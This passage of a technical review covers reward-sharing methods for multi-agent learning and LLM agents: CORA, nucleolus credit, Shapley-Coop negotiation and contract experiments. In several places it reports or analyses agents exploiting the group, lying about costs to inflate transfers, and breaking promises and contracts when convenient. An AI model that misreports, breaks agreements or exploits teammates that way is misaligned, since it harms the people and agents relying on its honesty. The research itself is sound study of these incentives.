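*CORA* (Ji, Xu and Wang, 2025; later revised) trains agents on credits from a relaxed core. A coalition's value is how much the team's expected reward would change if the coalition's members took new actions while the other agents acted as usual. In the first version, an agent's usual action is its most likely one. The revision also includes a critic that averages over all the actions an agent might take.

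In one of the paper's examples, agent 1 tries an action that would be worth 5 if agent 2 did what it usually does. But agent 2 also tries something new, and the result is −5. A shared reward would discourage both agents equally. CORA finds credits in three steps:

1. It requires that the credits add up to the team's result, here −5.
2. It requires that every coalition get at least its value minus ε. Agent 1's value is 5 and agent 2's is −5.
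3. It makes ε small, with an added penalty for unequal credits.

Without the penalty, the smallest possible ε is 2.5 and the credits are 2.5 and −7.5, so agent 1 keeps taking its good action. The penalty is included because the core alone can allow extremely uneven credits. For example, if three agents earn 9 only when all three try something new, credits of 9, 0 and 0 are stable, and the penalty changes them to 3 each.

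The credits depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. The first version's printed formula adds the penalty to ε with no weight, which in the example gives credits of −2.25 and −2.75, so agent 1 would be discouraged after all. The revision gives the penalty a weight of 0.01, which restores the credits of 2.5 and −7.5.

CORA does much better than the ordinary core on the relay example. If the robots usually relay and A tries working alone, A's new action is worth 8 − 10 = −2. B does nothing new, so its value is 0. The only stable credits are therefore −2 for A and 0 for B, and A learns to stay in the relay. The Shapley value of this game gives the same credits, so the improvement comes from replacing absent agents with their usual behaviour rather than from the core. Ben-Gal and Tong's result about averaging, described earlier, supports this conclusion.

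The first version also contains a proof that CORA's credits lead agents to increase the team's value, but the proof ignores what happens to the other agents' credits, as the SQDDPG argument does. The revision adds bounds on how much coalitions' policies improve.

CORA samples coalitions to save computation. Ji and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the credits satisfy most coalitions if the number of samples is roughly proportional to the number of agents. In a game with five agents and 30 relevant coalitions, 10 or 15 samples were enough for competitive results.

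The main comparisons are with MAPPO and HAPPO, two standard algorithms that give every agent the same team signal. CORA did better in four of five simulated robot tasks, and the revision reports higher win rates in all five StarCraft battles tested, with eight runs each. CORA also did well in small games with many local optima, where the main difficulty is moving away from a mediocre joint strategy. These results support judging agents by coalitions, but they don't show whether the core works better than other ways to divide the same coalition values.

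### Nucleolus credit in StarCraft

*Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm meant to get agents to form small groups that take on separate parts of a task. Each agent has a network for its own Q-value, and another network predicts what any coalition could earn. The algorithm looks for the coalition with the largest excess and adds λ times that excess to the reward in the agents' updates. It adjusts λ more slowly than it adjusts the networks.

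This matches the nucleolus only loosely, because the updates use the largest excess and ignore the smaller ones. If some coalition still receives less credit than its value, the added term also makes the credits total more than the team's value. The convergence theorem allows only a small λ. If the agents' shares of the team's value add up to 1, λ can be at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 with a typical discount factor of 0.99.

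The table shows approximate final win rates in percent.

| Battle | Nucleolus | SHAQ | QMIX | VDN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots, equal enemy | Near 100 | 45 | 80 | 85 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | Near 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | Near 100 | Up to 60 | Near 100 | Near 100 |
| 5 marines against 6 | Near 100 | 70 | Near 100 | Under 40 |
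| 8 marines against 9 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Corridor, 6 zealots against a larger force | Over 90 | Under 20 | Under 20 | 80 |

SHAQ, the only Shapley-based method in the table, did badly here. I would be careful about concluding from this that the nucleolus is better than the Shapley value. QMIX and VDN both won 100% of the first battle in the tests of Shapley Counterfactual Credits, so the baselines here may have had too little training or poor settings. In another task, with eight predators hunting four prey, the nucleolus method learned quickly, but QMIX had the best final result.

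Li and colleagues also show how units split up during a battle. For example, one stalker draws the enemy's fire while two others attack a single zealot. This is good teamwork, but QMIX and VDN also won that battle nearly every time.

### Which adjustments have faced a selfish learner

The table shows A's reward before and after each kind of exploitation. The nucleolus row uses the ordinary meaning of absence, in which B works without A.

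| Rule | Working alone | Suppressing B | Deleting B's maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 5 → 7 | 5 → 6 | 3 → 4.5 |
| Half team reward, half Shapley | 7.5 → 7.5 | 7.5 → 6 | 6.5 → 6.75 |
| Half equal share, half Shapley | 5 → 5.5 | 5 → 4.5 | 4 → 4.5 |
| Three quarters equal share | 5 → 4.75 | 5 → 3.75 | 4.5 → 4.5 |
| Cap of 5 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 3 → 4.5 |
| Cap at an equal share | 5 → 4 | 5 → 3 | 3 → 4.5 |
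| Nucleolus | 5 → 7 | 5 → 6 | 3 → 4.5 |

Only Willis and colleagues, among the experimenters described here, started with agents that had learned to gain at the group's expense and checked whether the adjustment changed them. Their agents traded shares of their own harvest, so the thresholds don't carry over directly to Shapley credit. The tests of HIS, CORA and the nucleolus method measured team performance. Caps and floors on Shapley credit seem to have no published tests, either of team performance or of their effect on agents that have learned to exploit the group.

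## Agents that have rewards of their own

So far, a designer has divided one team reward, and the credits were numbers inside a training algorithm. Agents that work for different people or companies each earn their own reward, so a Shapley division requires some of them to transfer part of their earnings to others. Each agent receives its Shapley value minus its own earnings, or gives up the difference if that figure is negative. Because transfers only redistribute what the agents have earned, the shares must add up exactly to the total earnings, which leave-one-out credit doesn't guarantee.

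### Paying for the lever

Transfers matter most in social dilemmas, where each agent can gain by behaviour that leaves the group worse off. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define these games by three conditions:

1. The group's total reward is higher when an agent cooperates, whatever the others do.
2. In at least one situation, the agent itself earns more by not cooperating ("defecting").
3. Every agent prefers a group in which all cooperate to one in which all defect.

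In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives the other player 3, and a player who defects gives itself 1. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, but each player always earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler case called the Escape Room. One agent has to pull a lever, losing 1, so that the other can go through a door and gain 10. Without a transfer of reward, neither agent has an incentive to pull the lever. Together they can earn 9 and alone they earn nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent at the door therefore gives 5.5 to the agent at the lever, and each ends up with 4.5 (10 − 5.5 and −1 + 5.5).

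The transfers also bring back the earlier incentive to work alone. In a variation calculated for this reference, the door agent spends 1 on a crowbar that it never uses. The crowbar would have let it escape alone and earn 6 after all costs. The two agents together now earn 8. The door agent's Shapley value rises from 4.5 to 7 and the lever agent's falls to 1, so the crowbar benefits the door agent even though it lowers the total.

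### Negotiating a price

Shapley-Coop is a set of prompts and message formats for language models. The agents announce what they plan to do, propose a transfer with a reason, and accept, reject or amend each other's proposals. During the task, each agent works through three questions:

1. How much could everyone earn together by cooperating fully?
2. Does my planned action help the others or harm them?
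3. What payment should I ask for if it helps, or offer if it harms?

After the task, the agents add up all their rewards, estimate what each agent contributed and negotiate the final transfers. Hua and colleagues call the two stages short-term and long-term Shapley reasoning.

The printed formula for the second stage gives agent i's leave-one-out credit instead of its Shapley value. It multiplies Shapley's weight for every coalition by the same number, the full team's reward minus the team's reward without agent i, and the weights add up to 1. In the Escape Room, each agent gets 9, for a total of 18 when only 9 is available. Halving both credits gives the right answer here, but it wouldn't if either agent could earn the full reward alone, because both would then get nothing.

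It's also unclear how an agent should use the record of a finished task to work out what the team's reward would have been without agent i. If it added up the other agents' recorded rewards, the lever agent's contribution would be 9 − 10 = −1 and the door agent's would be 10. These are the rewards the two agents already received, so neither would transfer any reward to the other.

### Escape Room, Raid Battle and ChatDev

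In practice, the language models reason about contributions in words, so the results depend less on the formula than on the negotiation. Hua and colleagues tested four versions in the Escape Room with the model DeepSeek-v3. The agents consistently failed without negotiation, and ordinary negotiation sometimes led them to cooperate. Short-term reasoning got them to cooperate, but the payoffs were often unfair because the first agent to reach an agreement could profit disproportionately. With the full method, the payoffs were close to the agents' contributions.

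In Raid Battle, four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss. A fireball damages the boss and earns the hero 2 points. Healing a teammate, or taunting the boss so that it attacks the taunter, earns only 0.5. The team also gets a shared reward for winning quickly with few losses. Hua and colleagues list each hero's damage for three runs at each of three difficulty levels. The heroes' total damage reaches the boss's starting health in eight of nine runs with the full method and in none of nine with ordinary negotiation. The full method also led the heroes to taunt far more often.

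The evidence that the rewards were fair is weaker. Hua and colleagues compare the negotiated shares with "expected" shares that aren't based on coalitions. At the first level, each hero's expected share exactly matches its share of the total damage, healing and taunt points, averaged over the runs, with each taunt counted as 300 points. Calculating a hero's Shapley value would require the outcomes of battles without that hero. The next table, calculated from the published shares, gives the average distance from the expected shares in percentage points and includes an equal split for comparison.

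| Level | Short-term reasoning only | Full method | Equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The full method came closest at every level, but at the second level it barely beat an equal split, which gives every hero a quarter. Short-term reasoning alone did worse than the equal split at two of the three levels.

The third test used ChatDev, a simulated software company in which language models play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The benchmark used counts of lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes to set a range for each role's share of the reward. Across two small projects, 7 of the 12 rewards fell within their ranges, some of which were wide (31–47% for the programmer in one project). The largest error was in the reward for a chief technology officer, who received 25% when the range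 was 5–12%.

The paper's main text calls these rewards "human-assigned", but its appendix shows the agents negotiating them. The chief executive agent asked for 20% because the project couldn't start without its approval, and got 5%. The programmer agent asked for 40% because there would be no app without its work, and got 35%. Both used a leave-one-out argument, which any indispensable member of a team can make.

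### When the stronger side can renegotiate

A Shapley transfer leaves both agents in the Escape Room better off than no deal, but the door agent may still refuse to transfer 5.5. If the door agent can make a single final offer before the lever is pulled, it can offer just over 1, since the lever agent would still do better than by staying put. Once the lever agent has pulled the lever, it can't undo the penalty, so it would accept anything above 0. A lever agent that foresees this won't pull the lever, a situation economists call the hold-up problem.

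*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests the question in its title with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product, which raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. In two of the contracts, the buyer has an option to buy at 15, which happens to be the Shapley price. The two can earn 22 − 8 = 14 together and nothing alone, and a price of 15 gives each of them 7. One of these two contracts also lets the buyer ignore the option and make a final offer of its own.

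| Contract | Games in which the seller adapted | Buyer earns | Seller earns | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option at 15, no other sale possible | 288 of 288 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Option at 15, or a new offer from the buyer | 0 of 288 | 9 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 10 |

The right to renegotiate raised the buyer's earnings by 2 to 3 and lowered total earnings by 4. In a separate test, new buyer agents offered at most 1 for a product that the seller had already adapted. Sellers invested almost exactly as before when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit, so that instruction did not cause their behaviour. By contrast, 67% of human pairs invested in an earlier laboratory experiment with the same kind of contract, even though the buyer could renegotiate.

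Shapley-Coop settles the final transfers after the task, when the agent holding the reward no longer needs anything from the others. DeepSeek-v3 still transferred reward when prompted to reason about Shapley values. A company that wanted its agent to earn as much reward as possible could leave those prompts out.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) studies unequal bargaining positions in a board game. On some boards, the stronger agent can reach its goal alone and the weaker one needs help. When the agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, they failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% with a small Qwen model. When they negotiated transfers of final points, the stronger agent gained 7.4 points on average from contracts in which it made take-it-or-leave-it demands. Binding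 contracts about specific moves raised the weaker agent's reward by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger agent's reward, so the stronger agent had little reason to sign.

### What Shapley values missed in Harvest

Heuillet and colleagues applied Shapley values to Harvest in 2021 to explain trained agents, not to set their rewards. Besides finding the idle agent mentioned earlier, they compared the values with three measures of the group's behaviour at different points in training: total reward, equality, and sustainability (how late in the episode the agents collect their rewards on average).

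The average Shapley value followed the total reward, and the individual values helped explain a drop in equality, which coincided with a low contribution from one agent. But the values did not measure sustainability, because they depend only on how much the team earns in an episode, not on when it earns it. If one team strips the trees early and another picks the same number of apples steadily, their Shapley values can be identical. An agent that takes a tree's last apple just before the episode ends loses no credit, although the tree will never bear fruit again. Longer episodes would include more of this damage in the team's total.

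### The least sharing that makes cooperation pay

Willis and colleagues approach the same dilemmas with a different aim. They look for the smallest amount of sharing that makes cooperation each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. In the simplest version, which they later used in the apple-picking experiments, an agent i that keeps a fraction s of its own reward r ends up with

s rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

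The highest s that makes cooperation worthwhile is the game's self-interest level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is 3/4, because defecting then adds 3/4 × 1 to a player's reward and cooperating adds the same amount, 1/4 × 3. With n players, if the 3 that each cooperator provides is split equally among all the others, the level falls to 3/(n + 2), or 1/4 for ten players. If each player's cooperation helps only one neighbour, the level stays at 3/4 for any number of players, as long as each player shares the rest of its reward with the neighbour who helps it.

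This method does not account for how fairly rewards are shared. In the Escape Room, if doing nothing earns 0, each agent can keep up to 10/11 of its reward. The lever agent then ends up with 0 and the door agent with 9, compared with 4.5 each under the Shapley value. Willis and colleagues leave fairness for later work and suggest the Shapley value as a possible measure of it.

One of their games has a "tycoon" who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with every other player at once, while the others play only with the tycoon. The table gives the payoffs for a tycoon and nine partners, calculated here from their formulas.

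| Arrangement | Tycoon | Each partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sharing, all defect | 9 | 1 |
| Everyone keeps 1/4 and shares equally | 9 | 5 |
| Everyone keeps 1/4, partners give the rest to the tycoon | 27 | 3 |
| Shapley value, with players outside a coalition absent | 27 | 3 |

Both sharing arrangements make cooperation worthwhile once the players have signed. But under equal sharing the tycoon earns no more than it would without an agreement, so it has no reason to sign. An agent may also refuse because it expects the others to cooperate anyway. In Willis and colleagues' example, the game Chicken, a player with this expectation can earn 4 by defecting but only 3 under the agreement.

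Willis and colleagues recorded a game of Clean Up, after training with shared rewards, in which one agent cleaned the river full-time and picked no apples. With s = 0.25 and seven agents, such a cleaner would get 12.5% of the reward from apples, and the six pickers would average 14.6% each. If nobody else would clean and each picker gathered the same amount, the cleaner's Shapley share would be 50%. Sharing can therefore be enough to keep the river clean while giving the cleaner only a quarter of its Shapley value.

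One advantage of sharing actual rewards over Shapley transfers is that agents receive nothing for alternatives they never use. If the agents had agreed on s in advance, buying the crowbar would only reduce the door agent's payoff.

### Calculating, reporting and enforcing the transfers

The agents first have to agree on who calculates the values. Shapley transfers also depend on the choice of stand-in for an absent agent, which made a large difference in Harvest. A designer can pick one stand-in and keep to it, but agents with their own rewards would each favour the one that gives them the most reward. Equal sharing needs only one number, but the general sharing method of Willis and colleagues, where each pair of agents can have its own rate, becomes impractical in large groups. Their program took 86 seconds for 17 players, and a 30-player game would need about 30 billion numbers to write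 down its payoffs.

Agents can also lie about their costs and gains. If the lever agent claims that pulling the lever costs 3 instead of 1, the reported total falls to 7, each agent is due 3.5, and the payment rises from 5.5 to 6.5. The lever agent really ends up with 5.5 and the door agent with 3.5. The door agent can also claim that escaping is worth only 6, which reduces its payment to 3.5. Each agent gains half the size of its lie, as long as they still make the deal. If the lever agent claims a cost of 6 and the door agent a gain of 5, there appears to be nothing to share, so they make no deal and lose the whole 9.

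Under equal sharing, an agent that hides one unit of reward keeps an extra 1 − s. This is 1/11 in the Escape Room and 3/4 in the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent gains the most by lying in the large groups that need the most sharing. An agent that can negotiate under several names has another way to misreport. The agents in the three Shapley-Coop tests had no private costs to lie about.

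Even an honest agreement needs enforcement. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents chose to break contracts when it was convenient, and concluded that compliance will need real institutional incentives. Willis and colleagues suggest courts or smart contracts, which are programs that carry out the agreed payments automatically.

Enforceable payments worked well in simple games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas. Without any agreement, the models got on average 7% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. When they could propose, vote on and accept binding contracts that attached payments to particular actions, they got 80% of the way. A Shapley transfer calculated after the task would be harder to enforce, because whoever enforces it also has to know what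 the team would have earned without each agent.
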